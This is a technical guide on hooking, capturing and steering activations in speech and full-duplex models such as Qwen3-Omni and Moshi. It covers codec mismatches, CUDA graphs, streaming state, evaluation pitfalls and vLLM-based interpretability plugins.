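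This requires an encoder that matches the talker's tokens, and Alibaba never released one. Chen showed that Kyutai's Mimi fits. A linear regression could predict each of Qwen3-Omni's codebook embedding tables from the matching Mimi codebook, but not from other Mimi codebooks or from a different codec with the same architecture. Chen then scored 512 recordings encoded in different ways. The talker preferred tokens from Kyutai's own `moshi` package with 16-bit (bf16) weights to every other version, by 1.2 nats per frame compared with standard 32-bit weights in Transformers. (A nat is a unit of log-probability.)

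Chen's code also passed a check. After greedy generation, a teacher-forced run on the generated tokens had a top choice for codebook 0 that matched the generated token in 97 to 100% of frames. A much lower figure would mean that the two runs had different inputs.

Transformers' version of Mimi handles an incomplete final frame differently from Kyutai's code. The two agree on only 5.5% of tokens in that frame, compared with 99.99% in earlier frames. For Qwen3-Omni's talker, Chen found that the difference came to about 1.7 nats per frame, averaged over whole recordings of around 44 frames each. That amounts to over 70 nats in the final frame, enough to hide most experimental effects. Padding the audio to a multiple of 1,920 samples before encoding fixes the mismatch.

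Exact token matches are a poor outcome measure in either kind of run. When Chen encoded the same audio on a different GPU with a different batch size, 24% of the tokens changed. All 16 tokens matched in only 38% of frames, though the codebook 0 token matched in 99%. Researchers who count changed tokens after steering could therefore mistake harmless variation for an effect.

### Hooks inside a codec or vocoder

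A transformer layer normally returns a tensor with the dimensions batch, position and width, while a one-dimensional convolution returns batch, channel and time. The expression `output[:, -1]`, which selects the last position in a language model, therefore selects the last channel in the convolution's output and raises no error. A steering vector needs an extra dimension, as in `v[:, None]`, so that PyTorch adds each entry to its own channel.

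The time resolution also changes from layer to layer. In the Hugging Face configuration mentioned earlier, Code2Wav multiplies the number of time steps by 2, 2, 8, 5, 4 and 3:

| Point in Code2Wav | Time steps per frame | Time steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Before upsampling | 1 | 12.5 |
| After both 2× stages | 4 | 50 |
| After 8× | 32 | 400 |
| After 5× | 160 | 2,000 |
| After 4× | 640 | 8,000 |
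| After 3× | 1,920 | 24,000 |

If a layer has $r$ steps per frame, frame $t$ covers roughly steps $rt$ to $r(t+1)-1$. Padding inside the convolutions can shift that range slightly. Changing the tokens of one frame and finding the first step whose activation changes gives the offset.

An edit to a single frame can also affect several seconds of later audio. The Qwen team describes Code2Wav as a convolutional network, but the Transformers implementation contains transformer layers too. In the same configuration, their attention window is 72 frames, or 5.8 seconds.

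Vocoders often work in chunks, and each chunk includes some earlier frames as context. The model discards the audio for those frames, but a hook inside the vocoder still captures their activations. The researcher has to remove these activations before joining the captures from successive calls, or they will be duplicated.

Flow-matching decoders bring another complication. They start from random noise $x$ and move it towards a spectrogram in small steps,

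$$x_{\tau+\Delta}=x_\tau+\Delta\,v_\theta(x_\tau,\tau,c),$$

where $v_\theta$ is the network, $\tau$ is the progress from noise to spectrogram and $c$ contains the speech tokens. Every layer runs at least once per step. With ten steps and a solver that calls the network four times in each, a hook fires 40 times per chunk. All 40 calls cover the same stretch of sound, so the call number stands for a stage of denoising instead of a moment in time. Activations from different calls shouldn't go into the same average without a good reason.

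### Steering speech after the text is fixed

Most work that edits activations this late in the chain comes from text-to-speech, and most of it concerns emotion. *EmoSteer-TTS* (2025) steers the transformer layers of flow-matching models without training. The researchers synthesized speech from neutral and emotional voice samples, saved each layer's activations, and took the difference between the neutral and emotional averages. Because the clips differed in length, the researchers first stretched or shortened each series of activations to the average length. This is reasonable for averaging over many clips but would be too crude for patching one clip into another, because the same relative position could be a vowel in one and a pause in the other.

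*DUET* (2026) steers hidden states at every denoising step and also adjusts the spectrogram with gradients that pass back through a vocoder. So a vocoder doesn't necessarily block gradients, though this one takes a continuous spectrogram as input instead of sampled tokens.

*CoCoEmo* (2026) applies steering to models that combine a speech language model with a flow-matching decoder, a split similar to that between talker and vocoder. It targets mixed emotions and emotions that contradict the text. *EmoShift* (2026) trains its steering vectors instead of computing them by subtracting averages, and adds them to the model's output embeddings.

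These hybrid models raise the question of which stage to steer. *A Geometric Perspective on Composable Emotion Steering in Text-to-Speech Models* (2026) compares the two. For mixed emotions, it adds up the vectors $v_e$ for each emotion in proportions $p_e$:

$$\tilde h=f_r\Big(h+\alpha\sum_e p_e v_e\Big).$$

The function $f_r$ rescales the result to the activation's original norm. LAION's failed steering had no such step, so at $\alpha=0.5$ a random vector would have increased the activation's norm by about 12% as well as changing its direction.

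The speech language model seems to be a better place to steer emotion than the flow-matching stage. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) summarizes an earlier comparison in which steering the flow-matching stage generalized poorly across speakers because that stage mixes emotion with the speaker's identity. The language model had a cleaner set of emotion directions. The paper itself applies emotion steering to a full-duplex model, apparently for the first time.

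In Chen's fine-tuning, the new voice likewise came from the weights added to the talker, not from those added to the code predictor, even though the code predictor produces 15 of the 16 tokens. The talker is therefore the natural place to look for a voice direction, although a study of weights can't show which layer to steer.

Chen also replaced single tokens in the vocoder's input with the second-best match and measured how far Code2Wav's output moved from the original recording. The results seemed to confirm that Alibaba had used the public Mimi encoder. But when Chen trained three decoders from scratch as a check, they all gave the same ranking, including one that had never seen tokens from that encoder, so Chen discarded the test.

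### Measuring the effect on sound

Studies of edited speech mostly rely on three automatic measures:

- **Transcription error.** A speech recognizer transcribes the audio, and the word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the length of the reference text. For omni models, the reference should be the thinker's actual text in that run. Otherwise, a change of wording counts as bad pronunciation.
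- **Speaker similarity.** A speaker recognition network turns two clips into vectors, and the score is the cosine between them.
- **Emotion scores.** A classifier rates how angry or happy the clip sounds.

All three can miss obvious faults. Chen fine-tuned Qwen3-Omni's talker on tokens from different encoders, including Transformers' Mimi with its mishandled last frame. About half of the resulting sentences ended in a burst of noise, but the standard scores barely changed:

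| Source of speech | Loud last frame, Chinese / English | Character error, Chinese | Word error, English | Similarity, Chinese / English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talker trained on unpadded tokens | 49% / 55% | 3.08% | 1.36% | 0.969 / 0.958 |
| Talker trained on padded tokens | 0% / 0.3% | 3.11% | 1.16% | 0.969 / 0.958 |
| Real recordings | 0% / 2.5% | 2.35% | 1.44% | – |

(The unpadded tokens are from Transformers at 32-bit precision, and the padded ones from Kyutai's code at 16-bit.)

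The English sentences with noise bursts had a slightly lower word error rate than real recordings, which makes sense because the burst comes after the last word and lasts only 80 milliseconds. Chen detected the bursts by comparing the loudness of the final 80 milliseconds with the loudest part of the sentence and counting anything above −20 decibels as a fault.

Emotion scores can also fail in the opposite direction, by giving broken audio high scores. The LAION clips that scored as most emotional turned out not to be speech. Classifiers learn from real voices, so their scores for noise mean very little. If a classifier picks the frames for the steering vector or supplies the gradient, the edit may exploit that classifier's quirks, so a different classifier should score the result.

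A sensible evaluation first checks that the audio is still speech, using word error rate, duration and loudness over time, and then measures emotion or similarity. If unintelligible clips are dropped, their share should be reported next to the score, because a strong edit that ruins 90% of clips could still score very well on the rest.

The unedited baseline should go through the same vocoder in the same way as the edited run. Chen lists bug reports that two serving programs lose 555 samples, about 23 milliseconds, at every chunk boundary in Qwen3-Omni's streamed audio, which causes audible clicks. If only the edited run uses streaming, the clicks would look like an effect of the edit. Listening to a random selection of outputs from each condition is the quickest way to find faults these measures don't cover.

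## Hooking a model during live streaming

In a live conversation, Moshi has to finish processing each 80-millisecond frame before the next frame of user audio arrives. To keep up, the model stores intermediate results between frames, and Kyutai's code replays recorded GPU work instead of running Python for every operation. A hook's edit can therefore remain in the stored results after the hook is removed, and hooks may not fire at all during replay because the Python code that calls them doesn't run.

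### State that persists between frames

The backbone's attention layers store keys and values for 3,000 frames in a ring, so after four minutes new frames overwrite the oldest ones. If a hook changes the output of `layers[23]` for three frames, layers 24 to 31 compute and store keys and values from the changed activations. Frames in the next four minutes can attend to these keys and values, even after the hook is removed. This probably helps explain how the three-frame steering at an interruption could affect an answer that came seconds later.

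In an early version of Mimi's code, each convolution buffers input between calls. It joins the leftover input to the new input, computes every output it can, and keeps whatever the next call will need. Suppose a convolution looks at 4 time steps, moves 2 steps at a time and receives 5 steps per call. The first call returns one output and keeps three steps. The second call then has eight steps and returns three outputs. A researcher who assumes that every call returns the same number of outputs would assign them to the wrong times. If a call has too little input to compute an output, it returns one of length zero, and a hook that reads the last time step will crash.

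Mimi avoids uneven chunks by accepting only whole frames; Défossez and colleagues removed support for partial frames in version 0.2.5a of the package. They also let users run several conversations in a batch and mask those with no new audio. A masked conversation keeps its old state, but the model still returns values for it, so a capture hook will record activations that the researcher has to discard.

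### Live runs and whole-recording passes

Streaming doesn't have to change the activations. Kyutai's test of its convolutions compares the output from streamed audio with the output from the whole recording, and fails if they differ by more than one part in a million. Larger differences usually have one of three causes.

When a later pass doesn't match the live run, the most common cause is different input. The model reads its own sampled tokens during a live run, and a later pass matches only if it reads the same ones. The user's audio can differ too. Défossez and colleagues mention that their web client skips frames to make up for a growing lag, while their command-line client doesn't. A recording from the user's computer may therefore contain audio that the model never received, so it's safer to save the tokens on the server.

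Some networks also use future context. Xiaomi (2025) uses non-causal attention in the vocoder of its MiMo audio tokenizer, so a frame's activations depend on later frames in the same chunk. The vocoder has more future context when it processes a whole recording at once than when it runs live.

The last cause is rounding. Kyutai's *Model Card for Moshi* gives the precision as bf16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. The GPU may also add numbers in a different order when it processes one frame than when it processes a thousand. Small differences are normal, but large ones at the first layer suggest that the tokens don't match.

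Kyutai's *Adding LoRA support (#249)*, a code change from April 2025, added a `forward()` method, intended for training, that processes a whole recording in one pass. It takes 17 rows of tokens, with the text first, and applies the acoustic delay itself. It then runs the backbone over all frames, followed by the depth transformer. The output scores line up with the original tokens, but a hook inside the backbone still receives activations in the delayed layout. Scores with no valid prediction are NaN, so use of the masks that `forward()` also returns is needed to exclude them from any average.

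### CUDA graphs replay without Python

A GPU runs small programs called kernels, which the CPU normally launches one at a time. One frame of Moshi involves 32 backbone layer runs and 48 depth layer runs. With a dozen or so kernels per layer, that makes about a thousand launches. A CUDA graph lets the CPU launch the whole sequence with one operation, as *CUDAGraphs in Pytorch 2.0* explains. It works in three stages:

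1. **Warm-up.** The function runs normally, and its hooks fire.
2. **Capture.** The Python code runs again while CUDA records the GPU operations. Hooks fire here too, but a hook that copies a tensor to the CPU and waits for it will raise an error, because CUDA doesn't allow waiting during capture.
3. **Replay.** For each later frame, the program writes the new input into the same memory and launches the recording. No Python code runs inside it, so no hooks fire.

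A hook that appends activations to a list may therefore save only one or two entries in a minute of conversation instead of 750. Any tensor saved during capture points to memory that each replay can overwrite. A hook registered after capture never fires. Removing a steering hook after capture also has no effect, because the recording already includes the addition.

In Kyutai's code, the generation class `LMGen` captures two functions as CUDA graphs. One covers the embeddings, the backbone and the text output layer, and the other covers all eight runs of the depth transformer. Python code samples the text token between the two graphs. Mimi's GPU calls also use CUDA graphs, so Défossez and colleagues warn that each call must receive the same amount of audio.

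Setting the environment variable `NO_CUDA_GRAPH=1` before starting Python turns off CUDA graphs, and `NO_TORCH_COMPILE=1` turns off compilation. PersonaPlex is based on Moshi and its package is also called `moshi`, so the same settings should work there. You can check this by running ten frames and counting the hook calls. PersonaPlex's offline script can also run entirely on a CPU, where there are no CUDA graphs.

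Even with both settings, a few hooks don't fire. Moshi's feed-forward module normally passes the weights of its two linear layers directly to a separate function, so hooks on those layers don't run, but a hook on the feed-forward module itself does. If the model has quantized weights or unfused LoRA adapters (small trained additions to the original weights), the code calls the linear layers normally and their hooks work.

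The April 2025 change also made the depth transformer easier to hook by splitting its attention projections into separate modules for each codebook. A hook on `in_projs[5]` in one of Moshi's depth layers fires once per frame, for codebook 5 only, so there is no need to count calls. Other models built with this code can share a module between codebooks, so the configuration is worth checking.

### How much speed the graphs provide

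Measurements on other models give a rough idea of how much turning off CUDA graphs slows a model down. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) found that graphs made prompt processing 1.70 to 1.93 times faster. PyTorch reported that CUDA graphs and other optimizations together doubled the speed of the text decoder in the speech translation model Seamless M4T-v2 and made its vocoder 30 times faster.

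Défossez and colleagues report that Moshi's practical latency on an L4 GPU is about 40 milliseconds above the theoretical minimum. This difference covers computation and everything else. If turning off graphs slowed this part by LMSYS's factors, it would take 68 to 77 milliseconds per frame, just within the limit. The slowdown could well be worse, because Moshi does much less work per launch than a model reading a long prompt.

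Small delays add up quickly. If the model takes 90 milliseconds to process each 80-millisecond frame, it falls 10 milliseconds further behind with every frame, or 7.5 seconds behind after a minute of audio.

The model measures time in frames, so with recorded audio a slow run does the same calculations as a fast one. Only a live user needs real-time speed, so for most experiments it's simplest to turn CUDA graphs off and wait longer.

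Hooks also require the Python version of Moshi. Kyutai's production version is in Rust, which PyTorch hooks can't reach.

### Recording and steering inside a graph

If an experiment needs real-time speed, hooks can work inside a CUDA graph as long as they only do GPU operations on tensors that already exist. CUDA records those operations along with the model's own. Xiaomi's wrapper uses the same principle for its vocoder by changing an attention mask in place before each replay, so the recorded operations read the new values.

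The following sketch steers one layer of Moshi and records all 32. The vector `v` is already on the GPU in bf16, `n` is the number of frames, and `strength(t)` returns the steering strength for frame `t`.

```python
layers = lm_gen.lm_model.transformer.layers
opts = dict(device="cuda", dtype=torch.bfloat16)
latest = torch.zeros(32, 4096, **opts)
gate = torch.zeros(1, **opts)

def steer(module, args, output):
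    return output + gate * v

def record(i):
    def hook(module, args, output):
        latest[i].copy_(output[0, -1])
    return hook

layers[23].register_forward_hook(steer)
for i, layer in enumerate(layers):
    layer.register_forward_hook(record(i))

store = torch.empty(n, 32, 4096, dtype=torch.bfloat16, pin_memory=True)

with torch.no_grad(), lm_gen.streaming(1):
    for t in range(n):
        gate.fill_(strength(t))
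        tokens = lm_gen.step(user_codes[..., t:t + 1])
        store[t].copy_(latest, non_blocking=True)
torch.cuda.synchronize()
```

The hooks have to be in place before the first step. When `gate` is zero, the model runs unsteered. Comparing a few frames with the same frames from a run without graphs will show whether the recording works as intended.

The same method works for small transformers that run several times per frame. *CUDA Graph Example* sketches how to capture all 16 steps of Qwen3-TTS's code predictor in a single graph. During capture, a hook on one of the predictor's layers would fire 16 times, and it could use a Python counter to write each activation to a different row of the buffer. Every replay would then fill the same 16 rows in the same order.

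Another option is to split the graph where the hook needs to run. SGLang, a program for serving models, can split a graph at operations that CUDA can't capture and run those operations normally. Moshi already has a break between the backbone and the depth transformer, where $z_s$ is an ordinary tensor. Code at that point can read $z_s$ or change what the depth transformer receives without turning off either graph. Such a change would not affect the text scores or the backbone's cache.

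### PyTorch's rules for compiled modules

`torch.compile` turns Python model code into optimized kernels. Constable (2023), in *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support*, explains how it treats hooks:

- Forward hooks registered before compilation should work if the user doesn't change or remove them later.
- By default, the compiled code doesn't check for later changes to hooks. Setting `torch._dynamo.config.skip_nnmodule_hook_guards = False` makes PyTorch check and recompile when necessary, but slows the model down.
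- Hooks on some common modules, including convolutions, cause a graph break: the module runs outside the compiled code. This could make a codec much slower.
- Backward hooks cause graph breaks too, and may all fire together after the gradients for a compiled section are ready.

A preview version of the same PyTorch page describes automatic recompilation when hooks change, so setting the option explicitly is better than relying on the default.

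If a hook contains code that the compiler can't handle, the decorator `@torch._dynamo.disable` makes it run as ordinary Python, as a user found in the forum thread *Hooks, dynamo, and unsupported builtins*. The decorator also breaks the graph. According to PyTorch, compiling with `fullgraph=True` turns any graph break into an error, which helps find unexpected breaks. The compiler's `reduce-overhead` mode uses CUDA graphs, so saved tensors may need cloning before the next frame overwrites them.

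### Storing an hour of activations

The backbone's layer outputs take up about 3.3 megabytes per second (32 layers × 4,096 values × 2 bytes × 12.5 frames), or 11.8 gigabytes per hour. The depth transformer's layer outputs add another 4.4 gigabytes per hour.

Attention weights would take far more space. The backbone has 32 heads in each layer, and each head can attend to 3,000 frames. At two bytes per weight, that comes to about 6.1 megabytes per frame, or 276 gigabytes per hour.

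Tokens take far less space to store than activations. At two bytes each, the 17 tokens per frame take 1.5 megabytes per hour, and a teacher-forced pass can recompute the activations from them later. If the original run included steering, that pass has to apply the same edits in the same frames.

A modern GPU can send one frame's activations to the CPU in about 20 microseconds, but waiting for the GPU to compute them takes longer. PyTorch queues GPU operations and normally continues without waiting for them. A plain `.cpu()` call, however, stops the Python code until the tensor is ready and copied. Hooks that make this call on all 32 layers would stop the code 32 times per frame.

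The sketch above avoids this by gathering the layers in one GPU tensor and copying them together with `non_blocking=True`. The destination is pinned memory, which the operating system keeps in place so that the GPU can write to it directly. Because the copy is in the same queue as the model's work, the next frame can't overwrite `latest` too early. The CPU must wait for the copy to finish before reading the result, or it may read old values without any error. For long conversations, you can use two smaller pinned buffers, filling one while a background thread writes the other to disk.

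### Interventions that depend on timing

The detector that triggers steering for Chang and colleagues is energy-based. A simple detector of this kind computes the loudness of each frame,

$$e_t=10\log_{10}\Big(\frac{1}{1920}\sum_{i=1}^{1920}x_{t,i}^2\Big),$$

where $x_{t,i}$ are the samples, and triggers when $e_t$ rises well above the background level. It can run before Mimi encodes the frame, so steering can start in the frame that contains the onset.

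The user rarely starts speaking exactly on a frame boundary. If speech starts 70 milliseconds into an 80-millisecond frame, it fills only an eighth of the frame, which is then 9 decibels quieter than a full frame of the same speech. A detector might miss it and trigger one frame late, which matters when the steering lasts only three frames. With recorded audio, the researcher knows the true onset and can shift the steering by a frame in either direction to see how much timing matters.

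A detector also needs a rule for when it can trigger again, or every pause between words could start another burst of steering. Background noise and echo from the loudspeaker can also trigger it. Chang and colleagues suggest that real deployments may need more robust voice detection, especially with noise or several speakers.

### Rolling back to the same moment

To measure what an intervention changed, a researcher would ideally rewind the conversation to just before it and continue without it. Both continuations would then share the same past, including every sampled token.

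Kyutai's early streaming code has methods for this, `get_streaming_state()` and `set_streaming_state()`. However, the first returns the live state instead of a copy, so the next frame changes the "saved" version as well. A real snapshot has to copy the attention caches, the token cache and all the position counters. It also needs Mimi's buffers and the state of the random number generator. The backbone's cache alone takes

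$$32\times2\times3000\times4096\times2\ \text{bytes}\approx1.6\ \text{gigabytes},$$

where the first 2 counts keys and values. That's manageable for a few branch points but not for every frame.

CUDA graphs always read the same memory addresses, so if the researcher replaces a cache tensor with a saved one, the graph keeps using the old tensor. The researcher has to either copy the saved values into the existing tensors or turn CUDA graphs off.

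It's often easier to run the whole conversation twice with the same seed and recorded user audio, with the steering strength set to zero throughout one run. The two runs should produce identical tokens before the branch point. If they don't, something other than the steering differs between them.

### Replaying the user's side

If steering changes Moshi's answer, a live user will reply differently, and the researcher can no longer tell how much of the later conversation comes directly from the steering. Chang and colleagues, among others, therefore play the same recorded user audio in every condition.

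Replaying recorded user audio to a steered model only works well up to the user's next reply. Suppose the recorded user says "No, the other one" after Moshi recommends a restaurant. If the steered model asks a question instead, the recorded reply makes no sense. The timing can also be wrong. If steering makes an answer two seconds longer, a reply that followed the answer in the baseline run now interrupts it.

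The cleanest design is to intervene once per recording and measure the result before the user speaks again. Longer recordings need user turns that make sense whatever the model says, such as a series of unrelated questions. A second model could play the user and respond naturally, but its responses would add another source of variation, and the test would measure the intervention's effect on the whole interaction instead.

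### Teacher-forced and free-running runs

In a teacher-forced comparison, the model receives the same tokens from both speakers in both conditions, so any difference in the scores at a given frame comes from the intervention rather than sampling noise. But the model never receives its own changed output as input. LAION's probes worked on teacher-forced recordings while its steering failed in free-running generation, so success in one setting doesn't guarantee success in the other.

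Free-running generation shows what the model would actually do, but small effects quickly turn into different conversations. Moshi samples nine tokens per frame, or 112.5 per second, and Kyutai's example code uses a temperature of 0.8 for audio and 0.7 for text. Suppose an edit gives each token a 1% chance of changing. The chance that two runs still match after one second is

$$0.99^{112.5}\approx0.32,$$

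and after five seconds it's about 0.4%.

If both conditions use the same seed, they draw the same random numbers and stay identical until the intervention changes a token. The random numbers still line up after that because Moshi samples the same number of tokens in every frame. An extra random draw in one condition would shift them, so a random control vector should be generated before the run sets its seed. Both conditions should also have the same CUDA graph setting, because a run captured as a CUDA graph may use random numbers differently from an ordinary one.

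Once the runs have diverged, matched seeds don't remove much noise, and a single pair of runs could differ by luck. With $Q$ recordings and $R$ seeds for each, the variance of the average difference between conditions is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{recording}}}{Q}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{QR}.$$

More seeds reduce only the second term. After a handful of seeds per recording, adding recordings usually helps more. Frames and tokens from the same run don't count as independent samples.

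The two designs work well together. A researcher can generate a conversation, save its tokens, and use teacher-forced runs to find which frames and layers respond to an edit. Free-running tests with several seeds can then show whether the edit changes what the model says.

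## Inference servers and their interpretability plugins

A live conversation needs a fast response, but many experiments need activations from thousands of recordings, or hundreds of spoken answers for each steering condition. For these experiments, researchers often replace Transformers with an inference server, a program that keeps a model loaded and processes many requests together. vLLM and SGLang are two of the leading open-source inference servers.

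Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company wanted to collect activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter text model, for 3 billion tokens. At 100 tokens a second, that would take almost a year. Goodfire's modified version of SGLang processes 14,000 tokens a second on an eight-GPU machine, so ten machines need about six hours.

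Speech studies rarely need that much. Goodfire says training a sparse autoencoder on a smaller model takes tens of millions of tokens, and 50 million Moshi frames are only about 1,100 hours of conversation. The better reason to use a server is that it can generate many spoken answers at once, while Transformers produces speech from Qwen's omni models one request at a time.

### What a server changes for hooks

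vLLM loads the model in separate worker processes, typically one per GPU. The user's script usually has only a client object, with no modules to hook. The code that registers a hook has to run inside the worker, and the activations then have to travel back.

Tensors also have a different shape there. The server joins the tokens of all current requests end to end, so a layer's output has the dimensions token and width, with no batch dimension. Suppose one request is reading a 200-token prompt while two others each generate a token. The output then has 202 rows. The expression `hidden[:, -1]`, which selects the last position in Transformers, now selects the last number in every row and raises no error. vLLM keeps the boundaries in `query_start_loc`, here `[0, 200, 201, 202]`, next to a list of request identifiers, so a hook can find the right rows:

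```python
i = req_ids.index(wanted)
mine = hidden[query_start_loc[i]:query_start_loc[i + 1]]
```

One prompt can still take several forward passes, because servers split long prompts into chunks. If memory runs short, vLLM may also pause a request and later recompute positions it had already processed. A simple capture hook would record those positions twice.

When prefix caching is on and two requests begin with the same tokens, the server reuses the first request's keys and values, so hooks receive no activations for those positions in the second. If the first request was steered, the reused keys and values could carry the steering into an unsteered baseline. It's safest to turn prefix caching off for experiments.

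With tensor parallelism, each of $R$ GPUs holds a slice of the weights and computes part of a module's output, and the GPUs then add up the parts:

$$y=\sum_{r=1}^{R}y_r.$$

If a hook adds a steering vector $v$ to each of the $R$ parts before they are summed, it adds $Rv$ in total. After the sum, each GPU has its own copy of $y$, so the hook has to add $v$ once on every GPU or the copies will differ. Capture needs only one copy, and Goodfire captures after the sum to avoid assembling slices.

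Many vLLM models use a fused kernel that combines the residual addition with the next layer's normalization, so a layer returns two tensors that have not yet been added. A capture hook that takes `output[0]` therefore gets only the feed-forward output instead of the residual stream. The usual steering hook still works because adding $v$ to either tensor also adds it to their sum. vLLM also uses CUDA graphs and compilation by default, and `enforce_eager=True` turns both off.

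### Four tools for vLLM

**nnsight's vLLM runtime** keeps the tracing style. The traced block runs on the model inside the worker, and the saved values are returned to the script. A trace can reference any module in vLLM's version of the model, but the module tree often differs from the one in Transformers, with the query, key and value projections combined in one module.

**vLLM-Lens**, a plugin from the UK AI Security Institute, does less but needs very little code. The user attaches arguments to each generation request (Cooney, *vLLM-lens*, 2026). `output_residual_stream` lists the layers to capture, and `apply_steering_vectors` gives vectors with their layers, strengths and positions. The hooks change only the rows of the matching request, so steered and unsteered requests can share a batch. The plugin compresses the captured activations, holds them in CPU memory and returns them with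 the response. It covers only the residual stream, and users must edit its source to add other hooks.

**vLLM-Hook**, from IBM, also gives access to attention. Its workers capture or edit data inside vLLM, and its analyzers process the saved data. Users can get the results through messages between processes, files on disk or shared memory. The tool could suit the method Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya used to select attention heads in Qwen2-Audio, but IBM's example applications are for text: detecting attacks on a prompt, ranking documents and following instructions.

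**interp-engine** comes from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of models. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes 34 standard hook points that users can read or write while vLLM generates. Neuronpedia validated more than 50 models by comparing outputs with Transformers and other interpretability tools, and found errors in some of those tools. The announcement also lists support for "multi-residual-streams", which are parallel residual streams inside certain text models and are unrelated to Moshi's token streams.

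### Benchmarks from the tools' makers

All of the following speed results come from the people who built the tools, and the named models are all text models.

| Tool | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM-Lens | 1,000 answers from OPT-30B, capturing one layer on one GPU | 8.1 times faster than Transformers, 10.6 times faster than nnsight's vLLM runtime, 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens |
| vLLM-Hook | Hidden-state extraction | Lower delay than vLLM's built-in method when capturing only the last token |
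| interp-engine | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Over 40 times the throughput of Transformers; about 7 times faster in a demonstration |

The vLLM-Lens comparison mostly measures the speed difference between vLLM and Transformers. The plugin ran about 20% slower than vLLM with no activation capture, which would make plain vLLM roughly ten times faster than Transformers.

The nnsight result is already out of date. Version 0.6.3 was slower than ordinary Transformers in this test, so its overhead cancelled the benefit of the server. In a provisional test, the vLLM-Lens developers found that a newer nnsight version matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU but was still 1.9 times slower on four. They caution that they tuned vLLM-Lens on the same cluster they used for the benchmark.

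IBM compares vLLM-Hook with vLLM's built-in extraction, which requires loading an additional small model, normally used to speed up generation, and so leaves less memory for the cache. vLLM-Hook doesn't need the additional model. Lin's two figures probably differ because the throughput figure counts many requests at once, while the demonstration shows a single generation.

### Thinkers in ordinary vLLM

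vLLM's own classes for Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni implement the thinker, so they take in speech but output only text. For Qwen3-Omni, vLLM builds the thinker's language model as a subclass of its ordinary Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model. A plugin that works on that text model therefore has a good chance of working on the thinker, with the audio taking up rows in the flat tensor like any other input.

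This is an inference from the code, since the vLLM-Lens and vLLM-Hook READMEs and Lin's announcement don't mention speech models. A researcher can test it by running one recording through both the plugin and Transformers. The number of rows from the plugin should match the prompt length, including the audio positions, and the two sets of activations should agree within rounding. If both checks pass, a server is a good way to collect data for probes of what speech information the thinker represents.

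### Attaching hooks to vLLM-Omni stages

vLLM-Omni extends vLLM to whole speech models. Yin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM-Omni*, describe a model as a graph of stages, each with its own engine, and an orchestrator that moves requests between them. Qwen3-Omni has three stages: thinker, talker and Code2Wav. The thinker and the talker each run in a vLLM engine.

None of the four tools documents a way to attach to these stages. vLLM-Lens is a useful test case because its README lays out its three steps:

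1. **Reading the request.** The plugin intercepts vLLM's generation calls. vLLM-Omni users call `Omni.generate()` instead, with separate sampling settings for each stage, so this step would need changes.
2. **Running the hooks.** The thinker and the talker use extended versions of vLLM's worker and model runner, so this step is the most likely to carry over.
3. **Returning the activations.** The plugin adds them to the response just before it reaches the client. The thinker's and talker's outputs also go to other stages, so the plugin would need a separate route for captures from each stage.

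Code2Wav needs different hooks. According to vLLM's *Async Chunk*, it receives a batch of codec tokens whose dimensions are request, codebook and time. Shorter requests contain padding, and the row boundaries that vLLM-Lens reads don't apply.

Until someone writes such a plugin, researchers can register plain hooks from code that runs inside a stage's worker. They would also set `enforce_eager` for that stage, which disables CUDA graphs. vLLM's benchmark shows how much this could slow the server at most. With 64 simultaneous requests, Qwen3-Omni completed 2.2 requests per second without CUDA graphs and 8.6 with them on all three stages. Without graphs, each second of speech took 1.15 seconds to produce, so the server couldn't keep up with playback. A researcher who hooks only the thinker can leave graphs on for the other two stages.

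Hooking the talker's code predictor in vLLM-Omni needs extra care. The predictor doesn't keep a cache within the frame, so each run processes the frame's earlier positions again, and a hook receives them along with the new one. vLLM-Omni also compiles this network, separately from the talker's CUDA graph.

MiniCPM-o 4.5 may be an easier place to start. The deployment guide *MiniCPM-o 4.5* turns CUDA graphs off for both stages and limits the talker to one request at a time, so a talker hook doesn't have to separate requests. The limit is needed because the talker, when given several requests at once, returns the first request's audio for all of them. The vocoder runs inside the talker's process, so one worker gives access to both.

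### Reading and editing the hand-off

Researchers don't need a hook to access the data that passes between stages. Yin and colleagues provide a dictionary of intermediate data for each request, and user-written functions can read and update this dictionary. Some of these functions run once when data moves to the next stage, and others run before every step of a stage.

For Qwen3-Omni, the function `thinker2talker_async_chunk` builds the data that the talker receives from the thinker. A wrapper can edit the result:

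```python
import functools
from vllm_omni.model_executor.stage_input_processors import qwen3_omni

original = qwen3_omni.thinker2talker_async_chunk

@functools.wraps(original)
def hand_off(transfer_manager, pooling_output, request, *args, **kwargs):
    payload = original(transfer_manager, pooling_output, request,
                       *args, **kwargs)
    if payload is not None:
        payload = edit(payload, request.external_req_id)
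    return payload
```

The researcher writes the `edit` function, which could save the payload or replace the prompt's hidden states with those from another recording, much as the `hidden_projection` hook does in Transformers. Here the edit comes before the projection, so the vectors have the thinker's width.

The wrapper has to be in an installed module because it runs in a stage process, where functions defined in a notebook don't exist. The stage's `custom_process_next_stage_input_func` setting has to contain the wrapper's import path. The *Async Chunk* guide puts this setting in a YAML block called `stage_args`, but according to vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, the developers have removed that format in favour of a `PipelineConfig` object.

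A researcher could record both hand-offs in one place by wrapping the connector, which carries data between stages. vLLM's *Disaggregated Inference for Omni-Modality Models* documents the connector's `put` method, which receives the names of the two stages, a key and the data. The data already passes through CPU memory, so saving it there needs no additional copy from the GPU.

Each stage passes on only what the next stage needs. The thinker sends hidden states from one layer, so studying any other layer requires a hook. The talker sends codec tokens to Code2Wav but no hidden states. Editing those tokens can test the vocoder, but probing the talker requires hooks inside its worker.

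### Full-duplex models

Moshi doesn't fit the way these servers handle requests. A normal request has a prompt, an output and an end, after which the server frees the request's cache. A conversation with Moshi can go on for minutes without the input being complete. In May, a design proposal from vLLM (2026) listed Moshi among the models that vLLM-Omni couldn't serve for this reason.

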